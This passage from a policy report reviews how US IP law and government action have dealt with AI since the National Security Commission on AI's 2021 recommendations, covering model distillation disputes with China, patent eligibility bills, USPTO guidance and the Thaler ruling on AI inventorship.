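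China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted. The claim that distillation is common has some support. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, as Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* recounts. But the American complaint is also about false identities and evaded blocks, which the reported statement did not address.

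There is clearer evidence that Chinese companies used distillation than of how much they gained from it. Toner (2026) told the Senate in April that the evidence of distillation was strong, but that distillation was "far from the only factor" in China's progress. Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek makes some of China's most powerful models, although it had by far the fewest exchanges in Anthropic's report.

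It is surprisingly hard to say which IP right distillation infringes, if any.

- **Copyright** protects expression, and distillation copies behavior. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares a model's way of reasoning to the menu structure in Lotus v. Borland, which a US court held to be a method of operation that copyright does not cover. Nor does an AI company own the copyright in text that no human wrote.
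- **Patents** fit badly, because a developer can imitate a model's answers without using the patented method that produced them. Sokhansanj points out that the leading AI companies have not even claimed patent infringement.
- **Trade secrets** are the best candidate, but a company can hardly call an answer secret when it sends that answer to any paying customer. Its lawyers could argue that thousands of coordinated accounts, or prompts designed to defeat safeguards, revealed more than a customer could normally learn. Sokhansanj thinks such a claim very unlikely to succeed under current law, while Mondaq's article describes the law as unsettled.

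The stronger legal claims against distillation are not based on IP law. Distillation often breaks the terms of service that a customer accepts, and a company that uses false credentials to get around a ban may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The Supreme Court narrowed that law in 2021, so breaking the terms of service alone generally does not violate it. Lee (2026), in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*, likewise argues that the legal stakes depend on how the developer got access to the model.

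The patent reform the Commission favored would not affect distillation, but the Commission also wanted somebody in government to examine gaps like this one, where no IP right clearly protects a valuable American asset. Sokhansanj would leave the gap open and act against the fraudulent accounts, because AI companies learned from everyone else's writing and software, and a right to stop others from learning from their models would entrench the largest of them.

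### Is Chinese patent law stronger?

The Commission feared that China would "fill the void" as American protection weakened. Cohen's testimony supports part of the comparison. China has gradually made more software inventions eligible for patents, while US courts have made fewer eligible. Chinese courts almost automatically grant a winning patent owner an injunction, which is an order to stop using the invention. A US judge may refuse one and award only money. Chinese trial courts decide IP cases in about six months and appeal courts in three.

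The Chinese system is weaker in other respects. Damages have traditionally been low, although the Commission noted that the law now allows up to five times the normal amount for deliberate infringement. Chinese courts publish only some of their decisions and have cut back on publishing new ones. Foreigners appear to win often, but Cohen warns that the record may be misleading if courts leave out the cases that foreigners lose. Foreign-related disputes may make up as little as 1 to 2 percent of civil IP cases.

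American companies can apply for Chinese patents and, if China's courts treat them fairly, get the same injunctions as Chinese companies, so China does not necessarily gain when its patent law is more generous than US law. China's rules may attract more lawsuits and give its courts more influence over global disputes, as Cohen fears, but they do not by themselves move research from the United States to China.

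### Chinese owners of US patents

Cohen's own evidence supports Duan's objection that stronger US patents would also strengthen the Chinese companies that hold them. Huawei, ZTE, the display maker BOE and CATL have all used fast-track procedures at the USPTO. One of these procedures relies on China's earlier approval of the same invention and has produced some US patents in under four months. CATL used fast tracks for more than 60 percent of its US filings. Some of the Chinese companies with the most fast-tracked patents are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies or on Treasury sanctions lists.

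Cohen nonetheless supports bills to widen patent eligibility and make injunctions easier to get. If both passed, CATL could more easily get an American judge to halt production at an American battery factory. The strongest reply is that Americans would hold many more of the strengthened patents than Chinese owners would. Chinese applicants filed 123,714 patent applications abroad in 2024. Even if all of them had gone to the USPTO, they would have made up about a fifth of its total. But the balance would vary by industry, and it could be much less favorable to Americans in batteries or 5G than in AI software.

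Cohen would deal with the Chinese owners separately, by making all foreign applicants disclose government subsidies and reconsidering fast tracks that China does not offer Americans on equal terms. Congress cannot easily strengthen patents for Americans alone, because treaties dating back to 1883 require countries to treat foreign inventors like their own. Cohen warns that abandoning that principle could invite retaliation, and a recent Chinese regulation provides for it when other countries use IP as an "excuse" to contain China. The United States has a lot to lose from retaliation. Cohen puts its annual trade surplus in IP licensing at well over $100 billion.

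## What the US government has done since 2021

No president has issued the order the Commission requested or created the Technology Competitiveness Council. Congress, the courts and the USPTO have dealt with many of the ten IP considerations, but one at a time and mostly without reference to each other.

### The Council that never met

Congress came closest to creating the Council in June 2022, when two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a House bill for it. *Lawmakers propose Technology Competitiveness Council to champion US innovation* (Albon, 2022) reported that the bill was a response to the Commission's final report. The bill followed the Commission's design closely. AIP's *To establish within the Executive Office of the President a Technology Competitiveness* (2022) lists no action on the bill after its introduction. The bill's lead sponsor, Don Bacon, also tried to add the Council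 to the annual defense bill through the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117-54* (2022), but this also failed.

In January 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Future Tech Transition* cited the Commission's proposal and asked the incoming Trump administration to create the Council within 100 days. It gave IP a much smaller place than the Commission had, asking for a plan to protect the IP of start-ups, small businesses and academic researchers, but not for a national IP policy. The project's companion memo, *Department of Commerce*, covered the department that the Commission had wanted to draft the IP plan. It mentioned IP theft and the USPTO's attachés abroad but proposed no IP strategy.

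President Trump set up the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology that month. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), it has up to 24 members from industry, academia and government, and its role is advisory. The Commission's Council was meant to coordinate departments instead.

### IP in the presidential orders on AI

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI came closest to what the Commission wanted. It directed the USPTO to issue guidance on AI and inventorship, and later further guidance that could include patent eligibility. But it did not call for a national IP plan or give the Vice President a role in IP policy. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

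Trump's own executive orders have mostly dealt with matters other than intellectual property. The three he signed in July 2025 covered AI exports, faster approval of data centers, and the political neutrality of language models that agencies buy, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). A November 2025 order launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program to use AI in science, and called for clear policies on who owns and licenses the resulting inventions, including those from AI-directed experiments. These policies relate to two of the Commission's considerations, contracts and inventorship, but only within that program.

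In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Its policy statement includes protecting American IP "from exploitation and theft by adversaries". The first tasks listed in the Congressional Research Service's summary, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, concern the cybersecurity of national security and defense systems. The order also describes how developers would give the government early access to their most advanced models. A passage quoted in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) makes this access subject to IP protection and nondisclosure requirements. The order therefore treats IP as something to protect, and the Commission had said that protecting it was already the government's main concern.

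### A national strategy without an IP policy

In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress also required something like the yearly technology strategy that the Council would have written. The White House science office must submit a strategy for science and innovation after each National Security Strategy. The Trump administration released one on 18 August 2026, the first under its title since 1995, according to *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (Willrich, 2026).

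The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) names AI as a battlefield priority and a technology that could transform security. It warns that potential adversaries are trying to steal American IP, and proposes stricter research security and investment screening in response. It also tells agencies to make patenting easier for federally funded researchers, help them commercialize their IP, and simplify reporting when the government transfers IP to companies. The strategy does not mention patent eligibility, inventorship or standard-essential patents, although it does call for stronger American participation in standards bodies.

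The White House now has a process for linking technology policy to national security. The science office and the National Security Council are to coordinate plans for each critical technology, but neither has been told to include patent or data law in those plans. This is fairly good evidence for the Commission's third premise in its narrow form.

### The same request, from a small group

In 2023, Elluru, who had worked for the Commission, recommended nearly the same steps to the Senate. In March 2025, Gupta, Iancu and colleagues complained in *Protecting Intellectual Property for National Security*, a report from the think tank CSIS, that policymakers still treated IP as separate from economic and security policy. They asked the President to state publicly that strong IP rights are important. They also proposed strengthening the existing IP Enforcement Coordinator, rather than creating a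 new council, so that one office could make IP policy coherent as a whole.

The Commission formally asked officials to assess ten questions, whereas the CSIS plan by Gupta and colleagues called for a "pro-IP leader" who would explicitly aim to strengthen IP rights. A coordinator with that aim would find it hard to conclude that some patents are already too strong.

Andrei Iancu, a co-author of the CSIS report and a former USPTO director, has kept making the argument. In January, he told a House trade subcommittee that enforceable IP rights were central to trade policy (Iancu 2026, *Testimony of Andrei Iancu*). In October, he and Chris Inglis, a former National Cyber Director, wrote in Fortune that Washington had neglected the IP system for years (Iancu and Inglis 2026, *Former Trump, Biden officials*). They also blamed poor coordination among federal agencies for letting rivals gain influence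 over technical standards.

These calls confirm that the government has still not met the Commission's request. They are weaker evidence that the country needs what the Commission asked for, because they come from a small, connected group. Iancu co-chairs the Council for Innovation Promotion, which campaigns for stronger IP rights, and Elluru has credited him with helping to explain to national security specialists why IP mattered.

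### In Congress

In October 2022, a year after the Commission closed, Senators Chris Coons and Thom Tillis wrote to the heads of the USPTO and the Copyright Office to propose a national commission on how IP law should treat AI. The two agencies held public consultations instead.

Congress had more success legislating against trade secret theft. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, requires the President to report foreign individuals and companies that have stolen significant American trade secrets and to impose sanctions on them. The government first used it in February 2026, against a Russian broker that had bought hacking tools stolen from an American defense contractor, though the Commission had worried mainly about China.

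The Commission called legislation the only practical way to reform patent eligibility, and Congress has had a bill to consider since 2022. The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act would replace the exceptions that judges created with a shorter list in the statute. Unmodified human genes and processes that take place only in the mind, for example, would still be ineligible. Business processes would generally be ineligible too, unless they could not practically be carried out without a machine. That would give a machine-learning patent like Recentive's a better chance.

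The current Senate version, S. 1546, has not become law. Iancu and Inglis wrote in October 2026 that many in Congress still opposed it. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

A newer bill would directly restrict Chinese owners of US patents. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Prohibiting Adversarial Patents Act of 2026* (2026) would bar companies on any of three federal lists, along with their subsidiaries and affiliates, from getting new US patents or enforcing the ones they already have. The lists cover Chinese military companies, Chinese companies under Treasury investment restrictions, and makers of communications equipment that regulators consider a security risk. The President could waive the ban for a company for up to 180 days at a time, after explaining the reasons to Congress.

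The bill's sponsors include John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China. He said in the committee's *Moolenaar, Fitzgerald, and Issa Introduce Legislation to Prohibit Adversarial Chinese Patents* (2026) that the Chinese Communist Party seeks US patents as part of a plan to steal American innovation. This is an odd argument, because a patent discloses its owner's invention to everyone. The better argument for the bill is that it would let Congress strengthen patents in general without strengthening Huawei's.

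Under the bill, listed companies could still file applications and the USPTO would still examine them, so their published applications would continue to count as prior art against American inventors. The bill would also strain the treaties that require equal treatment of foreign inventors. The waiver seems to have been written with this in mind, because it depends on whether there is an "essential security interest", a phrase that echoes the security exception in the World Trade Organization's IP agreement.

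The Prohibiting Adversarial Patents Act was under review in the House Judiciary Committee when the law firm Crowell & Moring described it in *Prohibiting Adversarial Patents Act of 2026 (H.R. 9142)*. Esfandiari (2026) notes in *Prohibiting Adversarial Patents Act Would Limit Patent Rights of National Security-Designated Entities* that an earlier version dates from 2023 and that Iancu's Council for Innovation Promotion has urged Congress to reconsider. So even people who agree that IP is a matter of national security disagree about whether to withhold patents from rivals.

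### At the patent office

In 2022, the USPTO began a series of public meetings on AI called the AI and Emerging Technologies Partnership. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it published an AI strategy that covered both IP policy and its own use of AI. Because the strategy came from a single agency, it could not bind the rest of the government. The Commission had criticized the existing arrangements for the same limitation.

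The USPTO has become more willing to treat AI inventions as eligible for patents. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law* (2026) describes examples from the USPTO's 2024 guidance. A general method of using a neural network to analyze a recording of several speakers is ineligible because it amounts to mathematics, but a particular method that separates the speakers and produces a new recording without the unwanted voices is eligible because it applies the mathematics to a technical problem. Iancu's group thought the guidance was too strict. The High Tech Inventors Alliance, which represents large technology companies, thought it was too generous and asked the USPTO to withdraw it, but the Trump administration kept it.

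In September 2025, a USPTO appeals panel that included the new director, John Squires, went further in Ex parte Desjardins. The patent application, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, described a way to train a model on new tasks without making it forget earlier ones. A lower panel had called this an abstract mathematical idea. Squires's panel disagreed because the method improved how the model itself worked, and it warned against excluding AI inventions from patents as a category. The USPTO later made the decision binding on its judges and added it to the examiners' manual.

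Desjardins is compatible with Recentive because the patents in Recentive applied ordinary machine learning to a new field. But Desjardins, like the USPTO's guidance, does not bind the Federal Circuit.

The government has done less on standard-essential patents. In 2022, the USPTO, the Justice Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology withdrew a 2019 policy that had supported injunctions for owners of these patents, and did not replace it. The USPTO set up a working group on these patents in late 2025. The government still does not check whether patents that companies declare essential are in fact essential.

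### Who is the inventor?

Of the ten considerations, inventorship has changed the most since 2021. The leading case is Thaler v. Vidal. Stephen Thaler applied for patents on two inventions and named an AI system as the inventor of both, saying it had conceived them without human help. The USPTO rejected the applications as incomplete, and the Federal Circuit agreed in 2022 because the Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual", which normally means a human being. Thaler argued that recognizing AI inventors would encourage innovation, but the court held that policy could not override the statute's text. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

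Thaler also lost in Britain, Australia, New Zealand and at the European Patent Office. South Africa granted a patent, but its patent office does not examine the substance of applications. The United States is in line with most of its allies on this point, though not because of any American policy of alignment.

The ruling left open the more common case in which a person invents something with the help of AI. In February 2024, the USPTO addressed that case by borrowing a test that courts use when several people invent something together. At least one human had to contribute significantly to every claim in the patent. Giving an AI system a general goal was not enough, but designing a prompt or training a model to solve a specific problem could be. The human could get the patent even if the AI had contributed as much as a human co-inventor would.

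The USPTO withdrew this test in November 2025. It reasoned that a test for dividing credit between people makes no sense when only one person is involved, and that AI is a tool like laboratory equipment. Examiners now ask the traditional question of whether a human formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention.

Suppose a chemist picks a protein involved in a disease and asks an AI system for a drug that blocks it. The system searches millions of molecules, runs simulations and proposes one that works. Elluru raised a similar example in 2026. Under the 2024 test, the chemist would probably have needed to do more than pick the protein, such as adapting the model to the problem. Under the 2025 test, the difficulty is that the chemist had no idea of the molecule until the system produced it. The 2025 guidance says that inventors may use AI to "generate ideas", which might help,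 but it does not specify when an idea generated by AI counts as the chemist's. The Congressional Research Service reports that some practitioners welcomed the simpler approach, but adds that the approach is arguably less clear for inventions whose core came from AI.

Elluru told the Senate in 2023 that the human-inventor rule "will not be workable" if AI reaches human-level general ability. At the same hearing, Google's head of patent policy testified that humans were clearly the proper inventors in current uses of AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Asks US for Guidance on Artificial Intelligence Patents* (2023). In June 2026, Elluru still accepted a human-centered test for existing tools, but IPWatchdog described that test as asking whether a human made a "significant contribution to conception", which is the language of guidance the USPTO had withdrawn seven months earlier. Ordinary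 applicants could probably confuse the two tests too, since a specialist publication did.

The case for changing the rule is that companies will keep AI-made inventions secret, or not develop them, if nobody can own them. This argument is most convincing for drugs, where clinical trials cost far more than the initial discovery and a competitor can copy the finished product. It is less convincing where AI makes inventing cheap, because society has less reason to offer a monopoly for something that would have appeared anyway.

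Patent applicants declare under oath who the inventors are, but under either test the USPTO rarely has any way of checking how much an AI system did. According to Elluru, most respondents to its 2023 consultation opposed making applicants explain the AI's role. A company can therefore name the chemist, get the patent and face questions about the AI's role only years later, when a competitor in a lawsuit demands the chemist's records.

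Even if the law changed who can be an inventor, a patent would still require that the invention not be obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field. Elluru expects this skill to eventually include the use of AI. An examiner could then reject a molecule as obvious if any competent chemist with the same AI system would have found it.

### The ten considerations, five years on

The 2022 bill for the Council is the clearest case of Congress acting on the Commission's proposal. Many of the debates over the measures below began before 2021, so their timing alone is a poor reason to credit the Commission.

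| Consideration | What has happened | Known link to the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Patent eligibility | New USPTO guidance and Desjardins; restoration bill not passed | None |
| China's "winning" narrative | No coordinated response | None |
| Chinese filings | AI search tools for examiners; no limit on filings | None |
| Contracts | IP rules for the Genesis Mission; 2026 strategy calls for simpler research agreements | None |
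| Data | No new right; 2025 limits on foreign access to sensitive data | Elluru repeated the call for a study in 2023 |
| Theft | Sanctions law of 2023; policy statement in the June 2026 order | None |
| AI inventorship | Thaler; guidance in 2024, replaced in 2025 | Elluru testified on it, with no known effect on the guidance |
| Global alignment | Courts in several allied countries reached the same rule on AI inventors | None |
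| Democratizing innovation | 2026 strategy calls for easier patenting by federally funded researchers | None |
| Standard-essential patents | 2019 policy withdrawn in 2022; USPTO working group in 2025 | None |

### Would the order have made a difference?

A skeptic could say that the government managed without a national IP plan. The USPTO wrote guidance on inventorship and patent eligibility, and Congress passed a sanctions law. Congress has lacked the votes to pass a bill on eligibility, and another proposal from the Commerce Department might not have changed that.

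The USPTO's first inventorship test lasted 21 months, and its policy on standard-essential patents lasted less than three years. Supporters of the order can cite these reversals in its favor, but both came after a new president took office, and Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months. An IP order issued in 2021 could have coordinated policy within one administration, but the next president could have revoked it just as easily.

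The gaps are better evidence for the Commission's proposal. In its August 2026 strategy, the White House tells agencies to speed up the use of AI in federal research and to make patenting easier for the researchers. A laboratory that did both could use AI to discover a valuable material and not know whether anyone could patent it. Only Congress can change the word "individual" in the Patent Act, but an official responsible for IP across the government might have noticed the problem and asked Congress to address it.

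An executive order could also have produced the assessments that the Commission wanted, without a vote in Congress. Officials could have gathered the missing evidence on prior art, 5G patents and data rights, and that evidence might well have shown that some of the Commission's fears were exaggerated. No administration has published an assessment of the Commission's ten considerations together.
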